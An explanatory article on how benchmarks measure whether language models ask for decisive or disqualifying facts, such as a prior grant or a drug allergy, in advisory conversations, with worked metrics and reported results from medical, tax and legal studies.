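# Why language models miss disqualifying facts in evaluations, and how to diagnose and correct it

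## What is a disqualifying fact, and how do tests check whether a model finds it?

A disqualifying fact rules out an answer that the rest of the case supports. For example, penicillin may suit a patient's symptoms, but an allergy rules it out. A compensation claim may be sound except that the deadline has passed. Doctors, lawyers and benefits officers learn to ask about them because the people they help often don't know that such facts matter.

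Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, face the same difficulty when people ask them for advice. A model works from what the user has typed, which may leave out the one fact that settles the matter. Researchers have therefore built benchmarks (standard tests used on many models) in which a model must ask for missing facts. A common score is the share of the missing facts that the model obtained, so a model can score well and still miss the one that decides the case.

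The example from here on is an invented model that advises small firms on whether to apply for a public grant towards new machinery. The owner of a joinery asks it whether to apply. The owner knows ten facts that the message leaves out. Nine are routine: the firm's legal form, its address, the year it opened, its twelve employees, last year's turnover, the machine it wants, the price, the supplier and the month of delivery. The tenth is that the firm received the same grant two years ago. The scheme excludes any firm that has had the grant within the last three years, so the right advice is not to apply. All figures for this model are made up to show how the scores behave.

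### The flip test

You can tell the tenth fact from the other nine by changing one fact at a time, keeping the rest of the case the same, and seeing whether the correct answer changes. Removing the earlier grant changes the advice from "don't apply" to "apply", but swapping the supplier doesn't affect it.

A *decisive fact* is one that changes the correct answer or action when it is added or removed. A *disqualifying fact* is a decisive fact that rules out an otherwise correct outcome. Some decisive facts change the answer without ruling anything out. For example, if the scheme paid half the price of a machine in rural districts and a third elsewhere, the joinery's address would change how much it should request but not whether it was eligible. A *routine fact* is relevant, and the application form may well require it, but it does not change the correct answer.

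The check can miss other disqualifying facts. As long as the earlier grant stands, nothing else about the joinery can change the advice, so a tester who tries the flip on this firm alone will label every other fact routine, even a fraud conviction that would disqualify any other applicant. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this masking for decisions that follow explicit rules. Its example is a benefit that requires both residency and employment. A mistake about residency reverses the decision only if the applicant has a job, because an applicant without one is refused either way. Changing one piece of evidence can also have no effect if other evidence in the file still supports the same condition.

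Their formal version of the flip test therefore has two stages. A piece of evidence first bears on whether a condition is satisfied, not satisfied or unknown, and the rule then combines the conditions into a decision. The researchers delete, reverse, weaken, strengthen or replace that one piece of evidence while holding the rule and the other conditions fixed. The evidence is decision-critical if at least one allowed edit changes the decision.

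Whether a fact counts as routine depends on which changes to it the tester allows. Raising the joinery's headcount from twelve to fourteen makes no difference, but raising it to six hundred means the joinery is no longer a small firm. Zhang and colleagues therefore fix the allowed edits without regard to their outcomes. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the true fact with what the model's records would lead it to assume. That seems more natural for an interview, where the danger lies in the default assumption.

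Tang and colleagues also put a number on how much a fact matters. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, consists of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles or scheduling staff, and an optimisation program can work out the best plan for each. A plan has a loss between 0 (the best possible) and 1 (impossible to carry out, or just as bad). The *regret* of a hidden fact is the loss that even the safest plan risks while the fact remains unknown:

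regret = the minimum, over all plans, of the larger of two losses: the plan's loss if the fact holds, and its loss if the fact does not hold.

When the same plan is best either way, the regret is 0 and there is no point in asking. The grant adviser has only two plans, "apply" and "don't apply". If either mistake counts as a total loss, the earlier grant has a regret of 1, because each plan fails completely in one of the two cases. The supplier's name has a regret of 0 because it doesn't affect which plan is best.

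Bad news can also have zero regret. In a candy-blending task from Ask2Decide, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best achievable profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but does not change the best recipe, so learning the price would not improve the decision. The true price of maltose does change the best recipe, and its regret is 0.093.

The regret of a fact also depends on what the model already knows. One Ask2Decide task is about door-to-door rides with two vehicles. The fact that vehicle 1 must return by 10:00 has a regret of 0.353 for a planner who knows only the records, but 0.007 for one who knows every other hidden fact. The regret of a 25-minute limit on ride length instead rises from 0 to 0.141 between the same two planners. Whether a fact is decisive therefore depends on the case, and a label carried over from one case to another may be wrong.

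Tang and colleagues pair some of these decisive facts with *twins*, facts of the same form about another object that leave the best plan unchanged. Vehicle 2 must also return by 10:40, but the same plan is best with or without that deadline. For the joinery, a twin would be a grant from a *different* scheme two years ago, which sounds just as important but has no bearing on the advice. Evaluators can use twins to check whether a model is picking out the facts that matter or just asking a lot of questions.

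### Two meanings of "elicitation"

Researchers use "elicitation" for two activities, and both bear on missed facts. In *fact elicitation*, a model asks questions to draw out facts that another party knows but has not stated. In *capability elicitation*, an evaluator uses prompts, tools, time and repeated tries to get a model to show what it can do. The *capability elicitation gap* is the difference between what a model does in a test and what it does once an evaluator has properly elicited the ability.

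*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of elicitation in one experiment. Its benchmark, VagueBench, consists of real requests to a commercial assistant with some information removed. When the researchers made the purpose of the requests unclear, the model Qwen3.5-27B asked a question 1.6% of the time and otherwise just answered. With an added instruction encouraging questions, it asked 38.4% of the time. The model's questions are fact elicitation, while the added instruction is capability elicitation, because without it the model would have seemed almost incapable of asking.

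The researchers conclude that training had suppressed the ability rather than failed to produce it, but their control gives some reason for caution. When nothing was missing from the request, the same instruction still raised the rate of asking from 1.6% to 42.8%. The instruction made the model more willing to ask questions, but there was little sign that the model could tell when a question was needed. Asking or hedging when the information given is already sufficient is called *over-asking*.

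### How a test runs

A tester starts from a complete case and splits it into *atomic facts*, statements that each make one claim and make sense on their own. Bystroński, Tagowski and colleagues (2026) did this for Polish tax law in *Factual State Discovery Benchmark*. They took 500 descriptions that taxpayers had submitted when requesting an official ruling and had a language model split them into 32,874 facts, such as "The applicant is a natural person". The model had to preserve every negation, condition, number and date, and leave out legal conclusions.

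How finely to divide the facts is a matter of judgement. The instructions in *PACE* (2026), a study of hidden conflicts in users' requests, warn against taking "atomic" to mean the shortest possible fragment, and keep together details that belong to one assertion. The choice affects the score, because splitting the joinery's address into street, town and postcode would turn the ten facts into twelve and reduce the earlier grant's share of the total from a tenth to a twelfth. Splitting the fact about the earlier grant would do more harm. It could become "the firm has had this grant before" and "the firm last received public money two years ago", and neither proves on its own that the three-year bar applies.

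Next the tester chooses what to hide, and so knows exactly what information the model is missing. Bystroński and colleagues withhold the whole description, telling the model only that a client wants a tax ruling. In Ask2Decide, the model receives a short request and a set of records, and the hidden facts are those the records omit or get wrong. VagueBench removes information in steps, so that "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" becomes, in its vaguest form, "Help me work on this article".

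The hidden facts are given to a *simulated user*, a program that plays the client or patient and is usually another language model. Its *disclosure rule* determines whether it reveals a fact unprompted, when asked, or only when asked a precise question. VagueBench has one of the more explicit rules. In one example, the simulated user has typed only "Palo Alto Japanese food", but the meal is for business, the budget is about $120 a head, and the user prefers a particular street and wants a private room. The simulated user never volunteers these facts. It reveals one when a question matches it in meaning, so "roughly how much do you want to spend?" brings out the budget. If a question matches several facts, it reveals them all. It answers any other question with a stock reply such as "you decide for me".

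The same broad question could succeed in one test and fail in another, because tests have different rules for what the person holding the facts will reveal. Suppose the adviser asks the joinery's owner, "Is there anything else I should know?" Under the rule of Tang and colleagues, the owner would reveal nothing, because the operator (their name for the person or program holding the facts) answers only questions about a specific object. The simulated taxpayer of Bystroński and colleagues answers a broad question with the essence of the matter in two to four sentences, which might or might not include the earlier grant. *The Dialogue That Heals* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests models as doctors, and its simulated patient picks up to three relevant facts for each reply.

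The model then asks its questions within a *turn budget*, the number of exchanges it may use before it must answer. VagueBench and the test by Gong and colleagues both allow ten. In Ask2Decide, the operator may send at most 15 messages. Bystroński and colleagues allow 50, far more than a real client would tolerate, to see the most that each model could find. Many tests also let the model stop early, and knowing when to stop is part of the skill. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) describes the task as finding the missing variables that determine the answer, asking for them in as few turns as possible, and stopping once they suffice. In AskBench, the benchmark of *When and What to Ask* (2026), a second model decides whether each message is a question or a final answer, and replies to questions as the user. The model under test must answer on the last permitted turn.

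A wrong answer at this point can mean that the adviser never asked about earlier grants, or that it asked, was told "yes, two years ago", and failed to apply the three-year rule. Gong and colleagues separate these failures by having a single fixed model, GPT-5, make the diagnosis from every transcript, so a model's medical knowledge cannot make up for poor questions. Tang and colleagues run a control in which the planner receives every hidden fact at the start. They also score the first plan separately from later revisions, since a rejected plan is a hint that something is missing. The tax benchmark measures only which facts came out and has no final decision, so it cannot show how missing a fact would have affected the ruling.

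Finally, a *judge model* marks each hidden fact as found or not found. The scoring program of Bystroński and colleagues picks out the 20 answers closest in meaning to the fact, and the judge gives a 1 only if those answers express every entity, condition and relation in it. The answer "we had some support a while back" gets the grant adviser a 0 because it gives neither the scheme nor the date. Such judges make errors, though perhaps not many more than people do. In a check on 50 dialogue turns from VagueBench, two human readers agreed with each other at 0.84 on Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and with the program at 0.80 and 0.79.

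### From marks to scores

Once each fact has its mark, the simplest summary is *coverage*, the share of all hidden facts that the model obtained, whatever their importance:

coverage = hidden facts found ÷ all hidden facts.

Two studies of models that interview software clients, *ReqElicitGym* (2026) and *From Chat to Interview* (2026), call this measure the implicit requirements elicitation ratio. The meaning of "coverage" also varies a little. *Optimal Question Selection from a Large Question Bank for Clinical Field Recovery* (2026), on psychiatric intake interviews, counts a field of the patient's record as covered once the interview has yielded any value for it, right or wrong, and scores correctness separately.

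Now suppose that the grant adviser finds each routine fact 85% of the time and the earlier grant 20% of the time. Its average coverage is

(9 × 0.85 + 0.20) ÷ 10 = 7.85 ÷ 10 = 78.5%.

If the adviser recommends applying whenever it has not heard of an earlier grant, it will send four in five disqualified firms to apply to a scheme that will reject them, even though its interviewing looks respectable. The contrast is clearer with a second adviser that is less thorough but asks more relevant questions.

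| Invented figures | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine facts found | 85% | 75% |
| Disqualifying fact found | 20% | 95% |
| Coverage | 78.5% | 77.0% |
| Disqualified firms told to apply | 80% | 5% |

Adviser A ranks first by coverage because coverage gives every fact the same weight, so one fact in ten can never move the total by more than ten points. Each fact counts for even less in longer cases. The tax descriptions contain 65.7 facts on average, so a single decisive fact is worth about a point and a half. Bystroński and colleagues list equal weighting among the limitations of their benchmark and suggest weighting each fact by its influence on the ruling, which amounts to a graded flip test.

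A more direct remedy is to report the *elicitation rate* for each type of fact, meaning the share of facts of that type that the model obtains before it answers. The 85% and 20% in the calculation above are elicitation rates. However, facts have to be grouped by their consequences. *ReqElicitGym* breaks its ratio down into interaction, content and style requirements, which is useful to a software designer. But a breakdown by subject would put the joinery's earlier grant under "finances" with its turnover, and average their rates.

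An adviser could reach a 100% elicitation rate on disqualifying facts by suspecting everyone. Measuring *precision* and *recall* together guards against this. An adviser "flags" a firm when it warns the firm that it is ineligible. Recall (R) is the share of ineligible firms that the adviser flags, and precision (P) is the share of flagged firms that are ineligible. VagueBench applies the same two measures to the content of answers, where low precision means unsupported assumptions and low recall means omissions.

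The usual way to merge the two is the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), which treats them as equally important. When a miss costs more than a false alarm, testers can use the F2 score instead:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R).

The F2 score is the general formula (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R) with β = 2, where P is precision, R is recall, and β is how many times as much recall matters as precision.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 grant applicants are ineligible. Adviser A flags 25 firms, 20 of them correctly, and mistakes a different grant for this one in the other five cases. Its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.2. Adviser B is more suspicious and flags 400 firms, 80 of them correctly, so its precision is 0.2 and its recall is 0.8. Both have an F1 of 0.32, but Adviser B has the higher F2, at 0.50 compared with 0.24. The firms might still prefer Adviser A, because Adviser B also warned off 320 firms that could have received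 the grant.

Another problem with F2 is that an adviser can score well above Adviser A without asking a single question. If it flags all 1,000 firms, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.1, which gives an F2 of 0.36. A tester who reports an adviser's F2 should also report the score from flagging every firm, and the share of firms with nothing wrong that the adviser turns away.

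## Which kinds of facts do models find, and which do they miss?

Models that interview patients ask mostly about the complaint that brought the patient in. They ask far less about past illnesses, allergies, family and habits, and a doctor who skips those questions can easily prescribe a drug the patient must not take. Two medical benchmarks support this finding about models with figures for particular types of fact. Two more benchmarks, one in medicine and one in tax law, give only the total share of facts found, but they help show how much a model misses because it runs out of questions.

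### Past illnesses and allergies

In *AIPatient Arena* (Niu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), twelve models each play a doctor in an outpatient clinic. The simulated patients are based on the records of 437 adults who had been in intensive care at a Boston hospital. The model asks one question at a time for at most 15 turns, then must name a diagnosis and prescribe drugs. GPT-5 then compares the transcript with the patient's record and looks for failings from a list that physicians helped to write, including omitting the past medical history.

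DeepSeek-V3 omitted it in 95.2% of consultations, GPT-5.5 in 92.8% and GPT-5 in 87.1%. The lowest rate among the twelve models was still 61.8%, from HuatuoGPT-o1, which had extra medical training.

| Model | Past history omitted | Questioning skill (out of 5) | Overall score (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.2% | 4.81 | 3.47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8% | 4.99 | 3.76 |
| GPT-5 | 87.1% | 4.95 | 3.69 |
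| Qwen3-235B | 83.5% | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 82.6% | 4.98 | 3.64 |
| MedGemma-27B | 69.2% | 4.82 | 3.41 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 69.0% | 4.81 | 3.53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.2% | 4.91 | 3.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.8% | 4.85 | 3.51 |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 4.87 | 3.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.1% | 4.80 | 3.51 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 61.8% | 4.43 | 3.57 |

The "questioning skill" score measures how a model asks questions. A model loses points for questions that are repetitive, unclear, leading or aggressive, but not for subjects it never raises. GPT-5.5 has the best questioning skill score and the best overall score, and it almost never repeated a question, but it skipped the past history in more than nine out of ten consultations. HuatuoGPT-o1 repeated itself more than any other model and has the worst questioning skill score. Someone skimming the transcripts could easily think GPT-5.5 was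 the more thorough doctor.

Newer models are not reliably better. DeepSeek's omission rate fell by 28 points between V3 and V4-Pro, while OpenAI's rose by 27 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.5.

The instructions also indicated that the history mattered, because they required each model to finish with a written summary under five headings: symptoms, medical history, family history, vital signs and allergies. However, they also required the model to write "Not available" wherever information was missing, so a model could complete the summary without asking for it.

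Niu and colleagues report that models often miss allergies and past history. They give no rate for allergies, but they publish GPT-5's marks for one consultation with a 71-year-old man. At step 15 the model asked again about his heart failure, which he had already confirmed. It never asked about allergies before recommending two heart drugs, lisinopril and carvedilol. GPT-5 marked the allergy gap as a major omission because it affects safety, and the missing family history, social history and mental state as minor ones.

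Twenty medical experts reviewed GPT-5's marks for 120 consultations from four of the models, and their median rating for the marks on information coverage was between 4.49 and 4.87 out of 5. But the experts could already see the marks, and it is easier to agree with a verdict than to reach the same one independently. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, though its omission rate shows no sign of bias toward its own answers.

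A model can also ask the right question and still miss the fact, because patients often reply that they are not sure. The rubric allows three turns to follow up, and the models failed in between 89.6% and 99.1% of these cases. They seldom asked about the fact in a different way. For example, a patient who can't remember the name of an old prescription might remember what it was for, or that it caused a rash.

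### Symptoms, history and habits compared

*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) compares several types of fact in the same consultations. It turns 1,387 diagnostic exam questions into patient records with 24 slots, such as symptom duration, past diagnoses, allergies and tobacco use. A slot stays empty if the question gives no information for it. One model plays the doctor and can take up to 20 turns, while another plays the patient.

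For 300 of these cases and five models, the researchers checked whether the doctor asked at least one question explicitly aimed at each filled slot. They then averaged the results within four groups.

| Type of fact | DeepSeek-Chat | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | Llama3-UltraMedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical changes and examination | 32.7% | 12.6% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
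| Symptoms | 10.8% | 18.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| History and context | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Lifestyle and risk | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

DeepSeek asked about symptoms roughly three times as often as about history, and Gemini roughly fifteen times as often. Both asked about history roughly three times as often as about lifestyle. The other three models' rates are so close to zero that their order means very little.

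The top row doesn't belong in the comparison because most of its facts were never hidden from the model. The model playing the doctor had the patient's examination findings in its instructions before the conversation started, and it was told to act out taking a temperature or measuring blood pressure. DeepSeek's 32.7% mainly reflects how often it acted out these examinations.

The absolute levels are a bigger problem. According to the table, GPT-4o asked about one in 200 of the available symptom facts. That is very hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where it used between 13 and 14 turns per consultation, a judge model found 97% of its questions relevant, and it had instructions to explore when the symptoms began, what they felt like and how severe they were.

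The paper's other measure of coverage adds to the doubt. In the main experiment, a judge read each question with its answer and decided which slot the exchange had filled. By that measure, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B obtained 37.2% of the filled slots, the most of the fifteen models. In the table by type, none of its rates is above 1.3%, so they can't average to anything near 37%. The method of matching questions to slots must be missing most of what the models asked. Mohamed and colleagues call the rates by type a lower bound, but the gap is too large to treat the 1% for lifestyle as the real rate.

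The difference between symptoms and lifestyle may be real even if the matching missed some questions. It would be an artefact if the matching missed lifestyle questions more often than symptom questions. Nobody has checked this, but it seems unlikely, because a lifestyle question such as "Do you smoke?" clearly points to one slot, while a symptom question such as "Can you tell me more about it?" could point to half a dozen.

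The history row also includes age and sex, which a doctor facing a patient would rarely need to ask about. Skipping those questions lowers the average for the whole row, so the row may understate how often the models ask about allergies and medication. The table also counts questions asked, while an elicitation rate counts facts learned. The simulated patient may mention a fact when it is relevant to another question, and the doctor then gets no credit for learning it.

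Even so, the pattern matches the one in AIPatient Arena, which used different patients, a different judge and mostly different models. MedRoundsQA also gave more explicit instructions, telling the doctor to screen for medications, allergies, past medical and surgical history and relevant social habits.

### Do models simply run out of questions?

A doctor who is limited to fifteen questions and spends eight of them on chest pain has seven left for medication, allergies, operations, family history, smoking, alcohol and everything else. Some omissions therefore result from the limit on questions, and a test with a lower limit will produce more of them.

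In MedRoundsQA, though, most models stopped before reaching the turn limit. Depending on the model, between 45% and almost 100% of consultations ended early. Three resident physicians also interviewed the same simulated patient for 60 difficult cases. They diagnosed 48% of the cases correctly in an average of 7.3 turns, while five models averaged 27% in 12.3 turns, so the physicians did not do better by interviewing for longer. There are no figures for which types of fact they asked about, so their advantage may lie partly in how they interpreted the answers.

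The limit on rounds matters more in the medical benchmark of Gong and colleagues, which has 3,000 simulated patients across 21 specialties and allows ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest coverage at 38.5%, followed by GPT-4o at 37.4%, and both used nearly all their rounds. A 7-billion-parameter version of HuatuoGPT-o1 came last with 18.7%. DeepSeek-V3 reached only 22.6%, but stopped after five questions on average, so the ten-round limit doesn't explain its low coverage.

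These totals aren't broken down by type of fact, but one of the experiments is relevant to the neglected types. Gong and colleagues gave GPT-4o-Mini a list of what a human doctor would normally cover, including demographics, symptoms, medical history and examination results, and told it to collect all of this before finishing. Coverage fell from 39.5% to 35.0%, although the model asked slightly more questions and a larger share of them were relevant. The researchers think the list made the questioning too rigid. It is also possible that the model found more of the history and less of everything else, which would lower the total while improving the part that matters for a prescription, but we can't check this without rates for each type.

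Bystroński and colleagues allow 50 questions in their tax benchmark, so a shortage of turns should be less of a problem. They divide their 500 cases by length into an easy half, averaging 28.5 facts, and a hard half, averaging 103.

| Coverage after 50 questions | Easy cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.2% | 48.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 74.1% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 70.7% | 38.4% |
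| GPT-5 Mini | 69.8% | 29.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 found more facts in hard cases than in easy ones, but a smaller share of the total. It found roughly 22 facts in an average easy case (77.2% of 28.5) and roughly 50 in an average hard one (48.6% of 103). Much of the drop in share comes from asking the same number of questions about a much longer story.

On the hard cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was still gaining facts at an almost steady rate at the fiftieth question, so more questions would probably have helped. GPT-5 Mini had levelled off at about 27% by the twentieth question, and the next thirty added only about two points. More questions would do little for a model like that, because it has stopped finding new subjects to ask about.

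### What the well-found facts have in common

A model finds facts more easily when they continue the topic the user has raised. In one of the easy tax cases, a company had rented an office and a production hall and paid for improvements. The lease ended before the company had written off the cost, and the landlord kept the improvements without paying for them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 obtained all ten facts in five questions. It established what kind of taxpayer the client was and which tax was involved, then drew out the rest with one broad question. Each fact led to the next, so the client could hardly explain the problem without mentioning them.

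Follow-up questions about a symptom don't bring out past illnesses, allergies and habits. Someone describing a cough has no reason to mention a reaction to penicillin twenty years ago, so the doctor has to change the subject and ask. The invented grant adviser has the same difficulty with the joinery. The owner writes about buying a machine, which leads naturally to questions about the price, the supplier and the delivery date. The earlier grant paid for something else, so it will only come up if the adviser asks about the firm's past applications.

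If the topic makes the difference, changing what the patient talks about should change what the model asks. Mohamed and colleagues give an example with two versions of the same heart failure patient, whose records contain identical facts. One version has little education and talks about eating too much salt. The model asks general follow-up questions and settles on a vague stomach complaint. The other version describes rapid weight gain and swelling, and the model asks whether the patient gets breathless when lying flat, the question that points to heart failure. The researchers picked this single pair of conversations to make a point, so it can't show how common the effect is. But it holds the facts constant while the topic changes, which none of the rates by category does.

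The example also shows that a model can stay on topic and still miss a fact it needs. Models cover symptoms comparatively well, but they sometimes fail to ask about breathlessness when lying flat, which is one of the facts they most need. Reviewers who hand-checked a sample of 943 wrong diagnoses judged that in 30% of them, the model had never asked the few questions they considered decisive. Their examples include this symptom, specific exposures for infections, and family history for inherited diseases.

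The order in which models ask questions could explain the rates almost as well. Doctors usually start with the complaint and ask about the patient's background later, and models have presumably learned to do the same. A model that stops early would then never reach the background questions, because they come last. To separate the two explanations, a tester could record the turn at which each type of question appears. If background questions were common in long interviews and rare in short ones, the order would explain most of the difference in rates.

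### When a low rate is not a fault

A doctor doesn't need to ask every patient about everything. In MedRoundsQA, Kimi-K2.5 obtained only 14% of the available facts but had the highest diagnostic accuracy of the fifteen models, at 41.9%. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B obtained more than twice as many facts and was right 35.9% of the time. In the benchmark of Gong and colleagues, models conduct the interviews and GPT-5 makes every diagnosis. GPT-5-Chat's interviews had lower coverage than Claude Sonnet 4's but led to slightly more correct diagnoses (68.4% against 66.2%).

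The omitted histories in AIPatient Arena look less serious when the goal is diagnosis. Niu and colleagues also recorded whether each conversation contained enough evidence to support a correct diagnosis. About two thirds of DeepSeek-V3's consultations did (299 of 442). The model omitted the past history in 95.2% of consultations, so more than 60% of consultations must have contained enough evidence without it.

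When Niu and colleagues looked only at patients whose conversations were sufficient for every model, diagnosis scores rose by 0.15 to 0.28 points, but medication safety scores changed by only −0.02 to 0.08. They suggest that safe prescribing requires other abilities too, such as recognising contraindications. It may also require other facts. For example, a patient's history of kidney disease may be irrelevant to diagnosing pneumonia but still rule out the usual dose of an antibiotic. A model can skip the history and still get the diagnosis right, with no sign that it missed a fact it needed to prescribe safely.

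A low rate can also come from a gap in the answer key. Bystroński and colleagues asked a tax expert to help write better instructions for the models, following the structure of the official application form. With these instructions, DeepSeek's coverage fell from 73.6% to 58.6% on a sample of easy cases and from 42.5% to 36.3% on hard cases. GPT-5 Mini's coverage fell by about four points on easy cases and rose by about four on hard ones.

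In the worst results, the expert's instructions had led the models to ask whether the client was registered for VAT, how the client's income was taxed and whether the parties to the deal were connected. A competent adviser would want to know all of this, but the taxpayers' written descriptions often left it out, so the simulated client couldn't answer and the model wasted a turn. Under this scoring, a model does better by asking about the events the taxpayer described than by checking the client's general position.

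The descriptions contain what someone thought the tax office needed for one particular ruling, so they may leave out disqualifying facts. If a client's VAT status would have ruled out the arrangement but nobody wrote it down, no model can find it and no score will show that it is missing. The exam questions behind MedRoundsQA have a similar bias because they were written to test diagnosis. A drug allergy rarely helps to identify a disease, so there is little reason to include one.

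Like the software categories in *ReqElicitGym*, the medical groups mix facts of very different importance. One sample record in MedRoundsQA describes a 55-year-old man with emphysema, a lung disease that smoking commonly causes. The record lists two facts about his lifestyle, that he smokes a pack and a half of cigarettes a day and that he drinks about four bottles of beer. A doctor who asks only about the beer covers half of his lifestyle facts, the same as one who asks only about the cigarettes.

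## Are the decisive facts really the ones found least often?

Answering this question requires studies that choose facts for their effect on the outcome, because rates by subject combine decisive facts with routine ones. Several such studies of medical and legal advice appeared in 2026, and they show that models often miss decisive facts. None of them compares how often models find decisive and routine facts in the same cases, so the claim that models find decisive facts least often remains untested in these fields.

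### Vomiting, and the question about diabetes

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) argues that most medical tests of language models begin after someone has already turned the patient's complaint into a clear clinical problem. Real patients may write something vague or guess wrongly at the cause. The paper uses the term *preformulation gap* for the distance between such a message and a usable description of the problem.

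To examine it, physicians wrote four short scripts. In each, the patient opens with a brief message and reveals more over the following turns.

| Opening message | What comes out later | What a doctor would worry about |
|---|---|---|
| Vomiting, maybe food poisoning | Diabetes treated with insulin, a skipped dose, strange breathing | Ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood |
| Sore leg, maybe a pulled muscle | One swollen calf after a long ride, hormonal contraception | A blood clot |
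| Stomach pain and nausea | Age 60, pain in the upper abdomen, a plan to drink and sleep | Heart trouble, among other urgent causes |
| "chest hurt" | Age 25, stabbing pain on the left when breathing | A collapsed lung or a clot, though a strained muscle is possible |

The researchers ran the scripts on three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Each model went through each script once without instructions and once with short instructions, for a total of 24 transcripts.

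The instructions set out four steps. The model should first ask the few questions whose answers would most change how urgent the problem seems, and give no home-care advice or list of causes until it has asked them. It should then say plainly whether a risky plan, such as going to sleep, is safe. Third, it should recommend a level of care that fits the urgency and the uncertainty, without sending everyone to the emergency department. Finally, it should write a short summary that the patient can read aloud to a clinician.

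The first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything in 9 of 12 cases without the instructions, and never with them. The number of first replies with at least three questions about urgency rose from 8 to 12, and the number of conversations containing a summary for a clinician rose from 0 to 10. The models corrected dangerous plans in 8 of 9 cases without the instructions and in all 9 with them. In the one failure, the 60-year-old typed that he was going to drink and sleep, and the OpenAI model interpreted this as drinking water.

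The chest-pain script was the exception. Even without instructions, all three models answered "chest hurt" with emergency warning signs and questions, and the instructions made the least difference there. The models seem to be more careful when the opening message sounds alarming. When the message was about a sore leg, which doesn't sound alarming, all three suggested treatment for a strained muscle before asking about clots.

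These 24 conversations can't show whether a model would have found the decisive fact, because the scripted patient reveals it whatever the model asks. The patient with the upset stomach, for example, mentions a "sugar problem" and a skipped shot in the third message. Hua and colleagues therefore ran 12 more conversations, on the vomiting and the sore leg, with a simulated patient that disclosed medical facts only in answer to a question. At a fixed point, the patient also announced a risky act or plan, such as the skipped insulin, so that every model had the same chance to react.

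Before that announcement, diabetes came out in one of the three vomiting conversations without the instructions and in none of the three with them. Similarly, in the scripted runs without the instructions, no model asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication in its first reply, and only one did with them. The instructions made the models ask questions before advising, but most of the extra questions were about other things.

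The wording of the instructions may be partly to blame. They tell the model to establish the patient's age, where the symptom is, how severe it is, when it started, how it has changed, and the danger signs for that kind of symptom. They don't mention existing illnesses or medicines. A model could follow them exactly, ask sensible questions about the vomiting, and never ask about diabetes. The researchers did not test a version that mentioned existing conditions, so nobody knows whether that would have been enough.

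The paper opens with how the consumer version of ChatGPT replied to the same complaint. The reply ends with four questions, and the third does include "any major medical conditions". But the question comes after a long passage about sips of water and bland food, and a patient who feels very ill might not read that far.

Once the patient revealed the skipped insulin, every model recognised the danger, so they had the medical knowledge and lacked only the fact.

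The sore leg case counts against the idea that models overlook facts *because* they are decisive. The long car ride matters a great deal, since sitting still for hours raises the risk of a clot, yet it came out in all six conversations. This is probably because anyone who suspects a pulled muscle will ask what the patient was doing beforehand. Suspecting food poisoning doesn't lead to questions about diabetes in the same way. This fits the rates by category, where models did better on facts that continued the topic the patient had raised.

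Six conversations per complaint is a very small sample. A model that brought out diabetes 63% of the time would still miss it three times in a row about 5% of the time. Hua and colleagues call their study a demonstration and warn against using it to estimate how common the problem is. They had no human doctors for comparison. They also did not count how many routine facts the models obtained, so we can't say whether the models missed diabetes more often than other facts about the patient.

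### Facts missing from legal questions

*InsufficiencyBench* (2026) is a larger test, built by lawyers. It starts from 58 complete legal questions and adds 144 variants that lack something material. The questions span six areas of law and 24 US jurisdictions, and practising attorneys annotated them. The model has to notice that a question is incomplete, name what is missing and avoid a premature conclusion. A model must recognise such a gap before it can ask a useful question.

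The benchmark sorts the missing facts into three structures, called *switch*, *gating* and *fatal prerequisite*. Judging by their names, each describes a way one fact can control an answer. The examples that follow do not come from the benchmark.

A *switch* determines which of several rules applies. If a driver was partly to blame for the crash that injured her, a few US states would bar her claim, while most would only reduce her damages. The right advice therefore depends on where the crash happened.

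A *gating* fact determines whether a body of law applies at all. For example, federal overtime rules protect employees but not independent contractors. If someone asks how much overtime a company owes her, the adviser needs to know which she is before calculating the amount.

A *fatal prerequisite* is a condition that must be met for the claim to succeed, however strong the rest of the case. A patient may have clear proof of a surgeon's negligence and still lose because the deadline for suing has passed. This category is the closest match to a disqualifying fact, and it would include the joinery's earlier grant.

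None of the ten frontier models scored above 0.46 on F2, the measure that weights recall more heavily than precision. The median recall was 0.44, so a typical model failed to name more than half of the missing elements. Low recall is enough to explain most of the poor F2 scores. At a recall of 0.44, even a model that never raised a false alarm would score only

F2 = (5 × 1 × 0.44) / (4 × 1 + 0.44) = 0.50.

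Some models hedged whether or not anything was missing, while others invented an assumption and answered as if the user had said it. No model identified and allowed for the gaps in the incomplete questions while also answering the complete ones directly.

The recall of 0.44 pools all three structures. Separate figures would be more useful because they would show whether models overlook a passed deadline more often than an unnamed state. But they still wouldn't show whether models miss decisive facts more often than routine ones, because every missing element in the test is material to the legal outcome.

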